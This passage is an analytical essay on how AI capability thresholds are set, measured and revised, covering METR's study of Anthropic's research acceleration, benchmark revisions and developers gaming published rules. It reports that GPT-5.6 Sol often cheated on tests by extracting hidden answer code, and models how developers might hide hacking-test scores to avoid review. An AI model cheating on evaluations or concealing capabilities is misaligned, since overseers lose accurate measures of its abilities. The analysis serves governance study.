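A threshold ratio of five is very high. A company whose models improved at four times the baseline pace for two years would make eight years of progress at the baseline pace without triggering the rule. Claude Mythos Preview would have triggered a threshold of two, though Anthropic's own threshold also refers to a full year and requires AI to be a plausible cause.

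The ratio can't show what caused progress to speed up. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether compute also jumped, but they think faster progress may justify more precautions whatever the cause, because risks such as cyberattacks would rise faster too. They acknowledge that the rule measures past progress. A new model's score reflects research done before that model was available to help, so progress may already be faster still by the time the rule triggers.

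### Safeguards as a precaution

Companies' decisions about biological and cyber risk have often depended on whether they could rule a danger out. Anthropic's first biological threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In May 2025, after the protocol-writing trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic couldn't show that the model was below this threshold, so as a precaution it treated the model as having crossed it. OpenAI put GPT-5 in its "High" biological category on the same basis that August.

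Anthropic has relied on more open-ended judgement for its next threshold up, which covers novel weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's evidence that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold was that no single attack plan seemed both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Other experts might judge the same plans differently.

OpenAI's two cyber levels also leave room for interpretation. A model is "High" if it can automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful weaknesses. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given a high-level goal. A test score can inform the choice of level, but someone still has to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened" or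 "many".

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber as a precaution, the first launch it had handled that way. In August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was "Critical". It designated the model "Critical" on 1 September, two days before it began releasing it to selected customers.

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped cyber risk as a category from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, with version 3.0. An earlier version had named it as a possible threshold but left the details open. Two months after the change to version 3.0, Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulated attack in some of its test runs. Anthropic still tests for cyber ability, but under version 3.0 no result would have automatically triggered new safeguards.

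A rule to act whenever a danger can't be ruled out depends on a probability cutoff, even if nobody states it. A company that wants to be 95 percent sure a model is below a capability threshold will add safeguards whenever the chance that it's above is more than 5 percent. That makes sense if a missed warning is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Unless companies publish their cutoffs, two of them can both say they "can't rule out" a danger while meaning very different probabilities.

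### When the tests ran out

Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described its most concrete task-based tests for AI research as starting to saturate, meaning they no longer captured further gains as models improved. The company still judged that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but with less confidence than before.

According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its researchers about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. None had thought this possible for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the respondents.

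A second round could have tested that suspicion, and the Delphi method would have required one. An organiser also needs to choose in advance how to turn answers into a decision. One "yes" out of 18 is a clear "no" by majority vote, but it could be a concern if the aim is to rule a capability out.

Staff gave much larger estimates of their own productivity. According to Todd, researchers' median estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and their average estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was four times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated around 12 times.

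According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if every technical employee could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post describes a gain this large as very unlikely. Todd is also sceptical, citing METR's earlier finding that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

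Even honest and accurate answers could overstate the effect on research as a whole if people are thinking mainly of the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose AI makes someone 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest. A day's work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 days, so the person is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Progress could speed up by less than that, because experiments still have to wait for computing time.

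METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size and framing. Outsiders also had trouble checking the rest because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

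### METR's study of Anthropic

METR later had much closer access to the evidence, with staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

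METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

This was an expert judgement based on a measurement. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

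The researchers then had to judge what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this number very uncertain and gave little weight to the staff's twelvefold estimate because people had answered quickly and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company.

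The guess about the cause matters because Anthropic's threshold compares the actual pace partly with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1. METR's range therefore includes values on both sides of a doubling.

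### Criticisms of the study

Much of the criticism has been about information withheld from readers. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Infobae reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

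Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, since a faster race would increase the risks the study was about. However, Anthropic decided what to redact and also benefits from the secrecy.

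The redactions cover some of the most important questions about the future. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the study and wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) Readers therefore can't tell whether METR's conclusion rests on strong evidence or on a lack of evidence either way.

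METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace seem faster by comparison.

thezvi's complaint is different. The post argues that the acceleration should have surprised nobody, because the AI companies had been describing it for some time, and notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, this is another case of well-informed people underestimating AI progress.

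Experts with access to similar evidence also disagreed about Anthropic's threshold. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a 1.97-times acceleration from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then, but Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the later study as showing that it had.

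The estimates are too uncertain to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. When a measurement is this close to a numerical threshold, applying the threshold still requires judgement.

### A threshold met by forecast

Five days after METR's study appeared, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces how the wording changed. In the first version, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the 2 November version, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It based the 10 November announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

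The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, reporting that the model did not appear to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because Anthropic's policy allows it to act on a doubling it either observes or expects. A model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to doing.

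The main weakness of the rule that Anterola and colleagues proposed is that benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Allowing for expectations is a reasonable answer, because a forecast can give a company time to prepare.

But a forecast is useful to outsiders only if they can check it, and Anthropic didn't specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR's list of evidence it couldn't share includes forecasts for future models. Suppose Anthropic had instead given a 70 percent chance that its index score would rise by at least 33 points in 2027, about twice the baseline of 16.36 points a year. Anyone with the scores could then calculate the forecast's Brier score at the end of 2027.

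It is also unclear how much changes once Anthropic meets the threshold. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and assess its models more systematically. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own.

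### Who decides, and when

The arrangements differ most in how early they allow a decision and how much of it outsiders can check.

| Arrangement | Earliest decision | Who decides | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | before training ends | the Commission, if the developer objects | the rule, but often not the compute figure |
| EU designation below 10²⁵ FLOP | once there is evidence about the model | the Commission, sometimes after a panel alert | the criteria, but not how officials weigh them |
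| SB 53 | when training begins | the developer, applying the law's tests | the rule, but often not the compute figure |
| Index ratio of 5 | when a new model's score is available | anyone with the scores | the whole calculation, if the company publishes its scores |
| Anthropic's doubling | before it happens | Anthropic | the conclusion, but little of the forecast |
| METR's study | after about 11 weeks of work | METR | the conclusions and less than half of the key evidence |

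A published formula can still depend on private data. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Someone applying the index rule only to public models would have missed part of the change. Auditors with access to internal scores could fix this without expert judgement about danger.

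Rules are more consistent than experts, but only if everyone uses the same rule. Model K falls under the EU's law but not California's, and a company with no cyber threshold could build a model that would cross OpenAI's. Anterola and colleagues argue that such differences pressure careful companies to match less careful ones, so they want a common minimum.

Accountability is weakest where a company decides whether a rule applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let organisations decide whether it covered them, and few then did what it required of those it covered. Company frameworks have a similar problem. A METR survey of 12 of them, cited by Anterola and colleagues, found that all included some accountability mechanism but only 8 set conditions for halting development. The European Commission can reject a developer's argument and fine it for breaking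 the rules, but nobody outside Anthropic has comparable power over the company's judgement that the pace of research has doubled, or over what it does next.

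## How is a rule revised as AI changes?

A scoring rule will go out of date because its numbers are based on the AI models that existed when it was written. Medical risk scores have the same problem, which statisticians call calibration drift. The probabilities they give slowly stop matching what happens to patients. Statisticians usually try a small correction before rebuilding the score.

### From one number to a new question

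The invented rule for Model K gives forecasts of 10, 30 or 70 percent. If half of the models with a 30 percent forecast turn out to be able to carry out the simulated attack, the simplest revision is to multiply the odds of every forecast by the same number. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 30 percent chance has odds of 0.43 and a 50 percent chance has odds of 1, so the multiplier is 2.33.

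Statisticians call this shifting the intercept, because it changes only a in the formula

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Here a goes from 0 to 0.85 and b stays at 1. Changing b rescales the slope, which helps when forecasts are too extreme or too timid. If b is 0.5, all the forecasts move closer to 50 percent.

| Old forecast | Intercept shifted (a = 0.85) | Slope halved (b = 0.5) |
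|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 25% |
| 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 84% | 60% |

Neither correction changes which models the rule ranks as most dangerous. If the ranking is wrong, someone has to refit the weights, which takes far more data. Dawes's rule of thumb is 15 to 20 outcomes per feature, so three features need 45 to 60. A regulator that sees a handful of frontier models a year might be able to estimate a new intercept, but not three new weights.

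Refitting won't help if a feature no longer distinguishes between models. Once every new model has a time horizon above eight hours, they all get 2 points for it, and the regulator needs a different feature or a higher top band. The biggest revision is to change the outcome the rule predicts, for example from attacking a simulated network to attacking a real one. The rule's track record on the old outcome is then weak evidence of how well it will predict the new one.

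### Noticing that a rule is out of date

Only about 2 percent of new models should score above the attainable-score curves from Zhang and colleagues, described earlier. If many more do, Zhang and colleagues take that as a sign that developers have found a better way to train models and that the curve needs refitting. On four of their six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. However, a 2-point shortfall would mean that twice as many models as intended had scored above the curve.

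A regulator can turn this into a trigger. Suppose it decides to refit the curve whenever at least 6 of the last 100 models exceed the limit. If the curve is still right, there is only about a 1.5 percent chance of that happening. If the true share has risen to 8 percent, the trigger will work about 82 percent of the time. For the largest developers, which release far fewer models, it could use 2 out of the last 5, which has a 0.4 percent chance of happening if nothing has changed. (These figures assume that models exceed the limit independently. One new training method, or several versions of the same model, could produce a cluster.)

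Refitting doesn't have to use the full testing budget. Zhang and colleagues found a way to choose which models to test that recovered nearly the same curves with about 20 percent of the budget, and with as little as 5 percent on some benchmarks.

Setting the trigger for a revision in advance matters because forecasters can always find an excuse to ignore a surprising result. For example, one trend has METR's time horizon doubling every 207 days, starting from 60 minutes in February 2025. Allowing for a factor-of-two error, its upper limit was about five hours in late November 2025 and about 6.4 hours in early February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly above the first limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 was well above the second. A policy of revising the trend after two such misses would have forced a revision that February. But that policy is easy to recommend now that the results are known, and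 a forecaster in November could reasonably have attributed the first miss to noise.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter approach for safety audits of AI companies, in which each finding states the conditions under which it is valid and lapses automatically when an important one fails. Auditors would also review a company after events such as a major release or a serious incident, instead of waiting for the next scheduled audit. A forecasting rule could similarly be valid only while no model has scored above 90 percent on the hacking tasks and no developer has adopted a new training method. The rule's author would also have to say how models will be reviewed after it lapses. Otherwise, they will go unreviewed until a new rule is written, at a time when their capabilities are hard to predict.

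### METR's new tasks

METR has revised its time horizon several times and published enough detail to show what each revision did. In January 2026, it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to exploit. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

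| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models hadn't changed. A rule with a three-hour threshold would have cleared GPT-5 on the old tasks and flagged it on the new ones.

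Comparing scores from different versions can also overstate progress. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. Dividing Claude Opus 4.5's new score by GPT-5's old one gives 2.3, which is higher than either. No single conversion factor can fix this, because some models' scores fell by more than half while others rose by more than half. Using one version throughout also makes the comparison more precise. METR notes that models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks, so some of the error cancels out.

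After METR revised its set of tasks, older models' scores mostly fell and newer models' scores rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. The new estimate was within the old one's margin of error, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure something slightly different. It considers the new set better and worth the change.

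The improvement didn't last long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. On 8 May, 99 days after announcing the set, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### METR's March correction

The March revision left the tasks alone and changed the curve that METR fits to the results. METR models the chance that an AI completes a task as

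chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that its software had been penalising high values of β by mistake, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty on 3 March reduced the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older ones less.

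The newest models were the most affected because there were few tasks long enough for them to fail. With so few failures on long tasks, the steepness of a model's fitted curve depends heavily on the easy tasks, which can produce odd results. When METR treated Claude Opus 4.6 as having succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the curve was steeper, so it stayed high for longer but then reached 50 percent sooner. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

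Other reasonable choices make as much difference. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if only METR's private tasks are used, and to 7 hours 38 minutes after a rough correction for errors in the estimated task lengths, though METR is very unsure of the second figure. The invented rule for Model K gives its top score for a horizon of eight hours, so Claude Opus 4.6 would earn that score under METR's standard method but not under either alternative. METR still thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

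METR also tested how well different curves predicted results on groups of tasks they hadn't been fitted to. The version that gave every model the same slope predicted best. The same trade-off favoured Dawes's equal weights, and it suggests that anyone revising a rule should be reluctant to let more of its numbers vary.

### Epoch AI's index and FrontierMath

A more basic problem with a capabilities index is that a model's score can change between versions even if nobody has retested the model. Ho and colleagues estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so new scores can change existing estimates. They suspect that the newest benchmarks look harder than they are because few models have done well on them yet. As better models arrive, those difficulty estimates should fall, and the capability estimates may change too. These changes can be small. For example,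 Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's o1 was 142.3 in one edition of its table and 142.7 in a later one.

The scale is also arbitrary. The index predicts a score from α(C − D), where C is capability, D is difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. If C is 2, D is 1 and α is 3, the result is 3. Doubling C and D and halving α gives 1.5 × (4 − 2), which is also 3, so both sets of values fit the data equally well. Adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public index uses a different scale, so GPT-5 scores about 150 there and 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale.

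A law that set a threshold at "150 on the index" would therefore have to name the edition. It could avoid much of this problem by referring to a model instead, such as "at least as capable as GPT-5", and recalculating both scores together. The rule for the pace of AI research described earlier is also fairly safe from changes between editions, because it divides one rate of improvement by another. Any shift or rescaling cancels out as long as all four scores come from the same edition.

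In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50, and the seven removed problems had been impossible because the answer key was wrong, its score would rise from 40 to 47 percent without it solving anything new. Such revisions affect panels too, because a forecast of "40 percent on FrontierMath" could be right on one version and wrong on the other.

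### Changing what counts as success

Some revisions are decisions about what to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR found that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. For example, a model that solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and another 20 by cheating has a success rate of 70 percent if cheating counts as success, 50 percent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 percent if those 20 tasks are left out. A forecaster might want the highest figure for a question about hacking, where finding loopholes is part of the skill, and the lowest for a question about useful research.

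METR went further in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported its newest tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

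Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, would change the outcome more radically, by replacing benchmarks with data on how AI companies use AI in their own work. Using that data, he finds that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His data include little or nothing from Anthropic, and employees choose which work to give an AI, so the mix of tasks may change as models improve. But if the aim is to predict how much research AI will do, a steep trend on tidy tasks could be the wrong thing to extrapolate, even after careful correction.

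### Changing a number in the law

METR could correct its curve in a day because it needed nobody's permission. Legal thresholds are harder to change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), a proposal for stopping dangerous training runs, points out that the European Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and add benchmarks by "delegated act", which amends details of a law without passing a new one. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and they can extend this by another three.

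California's process is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass any amendment. Neither the EU's figure nor California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP seems to have changed so far.

Bommasani and colleagues think compute thresholds may need updating very frequently because algorithms improve so fast. They also want laws to let officials replace the metric as well as change the threshold. Otherwise a regulator could keep adjusting a compute threshold after compute has stopped being informative.

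It is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. If a law is meant to cover models with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as developers learn to produce that ability with less compute, but if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models get larger. The AI Act defines the capabilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models, which is an argument for raising the threshold. However, a model that could help someone attack a power station is no less dangerous once a more advanced model exists.

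### What a delay costs

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three to six each year, and the EU leaves its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP for 18 months.

| | Falls 3 times a year | Falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall after 18 months | 3^1.5 = 5.2 times | 6^1.5 = 14.7 times |
| Compute that now does what 10²⁵ FLOP did | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
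| Old equivalent of a model just under the threshold | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The presumption would miss every model whose compute falls between the second row's figure and 10²⁵ FLOP, although each would be at least as capable as a model that was only just covered 18 months earlier. The hypothetical model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the earlier comparison of laws is one of these. At the slower rate, it would be about as capable as Model K, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

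At these rates, a yearly review is too slow. The threshold is off by a factor of two after about five to eight months, and would be off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 after just the three months allowed for objections to a delegated act.

One solution is for the rule to lower its threshold on a schedule. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that fell by a factor of four each year would be 1.25 × 10²⁴ after 18 months. That would be about 1.5 times too low if the compute needed actually fell by a factor of three each year, and 1.8 times too high if it fell by a factor of six. Both errors are much smaller than if the threshold had stayed fixed. Al Ramiah and colleagues instead suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model is measured reaching a given level of performance with less compute than before. If a score that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP now takes 4 × 10²⁴, the threshold would fall by 60 percent.

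The result would depend on the test, though. The curves from Zhang and colleagues suggest that a threshold tied to mathematics would fall quickly, while one tied to general knowledge might hardly move. Nobody has measured the rate for biological uplift, so a rate of three to six could be badly wrong for it.

Time horizons can change even faster. If they double every four months, they grow about 23-fold in 18 months. Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour when someone writes a rule whose top band starts at eight hours. The best models will reach that band after a year and have a horizon of about 23 hours after 18 months. For the last six months, the rule will give the same score to every model with a horizon above eight hours. A testing organisation that needs 18 months to build new tasks has to design them for models with horizons about 23 times as long as those of the best models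 it can try them on at the start.

These figures assume a steady pace. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate could be too high, as explained earlier, but Infobae reports that METR also thought it could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks. If efficiency gains also became twice as fast, which METR didn't show, an 18-month delay would have the same effect as a three-year delay did before, a factor of 27 at the slower rate in the table.

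### How panels change their minds

A panel can change its forecast without a delegated act, and one member can do it in an afternoon. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecaster who had predicted the best 50 percent time horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but the forecaster raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Early in the year, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours. If the best time horizon doubles every four months from there, it will exceed 70 hours by the end of December.

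This revision is unusually easy to follow because the forecaster wrote down the original numbers, the trend behind them and the result that contradicted them. Without such a record, people can disagree about whether anything surprising has happened. After METR's study of Anthropic, thezvi reported that many people now expected faster progress, and that he had made his own major changes before the study came out. Both claims may be true, but they are hard to check unless everyone stated their forecasts in advance.

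A record also helps stop people from counting evidence twice. Suppose a panellist moves from 30 to 50 percent after reading about a METR study. That multiplies the odds by 2.33, the same correction as the intercept shift described earlier, and it is reasonable if the study's result is 2.33 times as likely when the capability is coming as when it is not. If the panellist then reads two more articles about the same study and reacts to each as if it were new, the forecast climbs to 84 percent. An organiser who sees only the three forecasts would think that new evidence had arrived each time.

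Delphi organisers already ask members for their reasons, so they could also ask which result changed each forecast, which version of the test it came from, and how much it changed the odds. This would slow revisions, but other people could then undo the change if the result turned out to be wrong. For instance, anyone who had raised a forecast because of a time horizon published in February 2026 would have known to recheck it after METR's correction in March.

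## Can developers optimise against a published rule before it is revised?

Until a published rule is revised, developers know exactly which features it uses. They can game the rule by changing a feature's measured value without changing the capability that the feature stands for. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much they gain, how much effort and money it takes, and how long the rule will last.

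*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem using the finding that children from homes with more books tend to do better at school. If a school chose pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The paper describes a game in which a "jury" publishes a rule and a "contestant" then decides whether to change their features before the jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to the contestant and rejection −1, so the contestant will change their features to turn a rejection into an acceptance if the change itself lowers their payoff by less than 2.

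With a rule for AI, the gain builds up every month until someone revises the rule. If staying below the threshold saves a developer b a month, the next revision is m months away and gaming costs c, then gaming pays when

b × m > c

Suppose Model K's successor has the same compute and time horizon but scores 74 percent on the hacking tasks. Under the invented rule it gets 6 points, so the forecast is 70 percent and the model goes to a full review. If the developer can lower the measured score to 69 percent, the total falls to 4 points, the forecast falls to 30 percent and there is no review. Suppose also that hiding each percentage point costs $3 million, and that avoiding the review and the resulting safeguards saves $2 million a month. Hiding five percentage points then costs $15 million, which the developer recovers in 7.5 months. Gaming the rule is profitable if the next revision is 18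 months away, since the developer saves $36 million, but not if it is six months away, since the developer saves only $12 million. The period for objecting to an EU delegated act can take up six of those 7.5 months.

Gaming the rule is worthwhile only for models that score fairly near the threshold. When the revision is 18 months away, it is worth hiding up to 12 points, so a model with a true score between 70 and 81 percent could fall below the threshold. When the revision is six months away, the range is only 70 to 73 percent. A revision that changes only the threshold may not end the gaming. If the same method works against the new threshold, the developer can reuse what it has already developed.

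### Allowing for gaming in advance

Hardt and colleagues suggest that whoever sets the rule should predict how the people being scored will respond, and choose a rule that will still work after they do. In the 18-month example, the regulator could set the threshold at 58 percent instead of 70. A developer whose model really scores 70 can't get it below 58, so the model goes to review. The lower threshold also causes false alarms, because honest developers whose models score between 58 and 69 percent now face a review. If the regulator revised the rule every six months, a threshold of 66 percent would be enough.

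Designing a rule to anticipate gaming can work well when the prediction is right. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) tested this idea on several datasets, including one of spam. A standard filter classified 81 percent of cases correctly without gaming, but only about 54 percent once simulated spammers adapted to it, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A filter that anticipated the spammers' response got about 80 percent right. Real spammers may behave less predictably than simulated ones, and nobody has measured how much money or effort an AI company would need to hide a percentage point of a model's test score.

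### When revisions chase the gaming

Most organisations refit a rule when it stops working. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when using the rule causes the change that makes it stop working. They call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Gaming is a special case, in which people respond to a published rule by changing the features they present.

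An organisation that repeatedly refits its rule can settle on a stable one, which it would choose again after seeing how people respond to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, gives the condition for this as ε < γ/β, where ε is how strongly the data shift when the rule changes, γ is how sharply the measure of error curves, and β is how smoothly it curves. If people react too strongly, refitting may never settle.

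If a regulator keeps lowering a threshold because developers hide capabilities, the threshold can settle or keep falling, depending on how strongly developers respond. Suppose a regulator wants to review every model whose true score on the hacking tasks is 70 percent or more. Developers first hide 10 points, so the regulator lowers the threshold to 60. More developers now have a reason to hide points, and they share techniques, so they hide an extra half point for every point the threshold is below 70. The regulator then lowers the threshold to 55, 52.5 and about 51, and it eventually settles at 50. If developers instead hide an extra 1.2 points for every point, the threshold falls from 60 to 48, 34 and 16, and the next one would be below zero.

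Perdomo and colleagues show that even a stable rule may not be the best one, because a different rule can do better once each rule's effect on behaviour is taken into account. A regulator that keeps adjusting the threshold for hacking scores might never discover that a feature harder to fake would have worked better.

### Gaming or a real change?

A developer can also lower a hacking score by making the model less dangerous, which is what a regulator wants. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish improvement, which changes both the prediction and the outcome, from gaming, which changes only the prediction.

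The paper's example is a software company that prefers job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages applicants to improve. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, applicants will do extra work without becoming better at the job. The same data could fit either explanation.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome, because anyone who could reliably design such rules could use them to discover the causes. A rule can forecast well without a causal theory, as Burgess's count of parole factors did, but its author needs a causal theory to know how developers' responses to the rule will affect the danger.

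A rule can help even if the feature it measures doesn't cause the danger. For example, if the easiest way for developers to lower a model's score on a biology test is to remove virology papers from its training data, the model may become less useful to an attacker. If it is easier to run the test with poor tools, they can lower the score without reducing the danger. Making the test harder to fake could push developers towards removing the papers instead.

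### Colombia's poverty score

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from welfare programmes. In the 1990s, Colombia's government surveyed poor households and gave each a score, and only households below a cut-off could receive benefits such as health insurance.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, counted the households at each score. Without gaming, about as many households should fall just below a cut-off as just above it. A sharp break appeared at the cut-off when the government released the formula to local officials. According to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the manipulation corresponded to 7 percent of the country's health and social security budget.

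The amount of gaming depended on local politics. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, presumably because officials had more to gain from handing out benefits. The working-paper version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* also links a smaller break to more community organisations. In an appendix, Camacho and Conover use the number of these organisations and newspaper circulation as proxies for how hard it is to cheat, since more people watching may make it harder.

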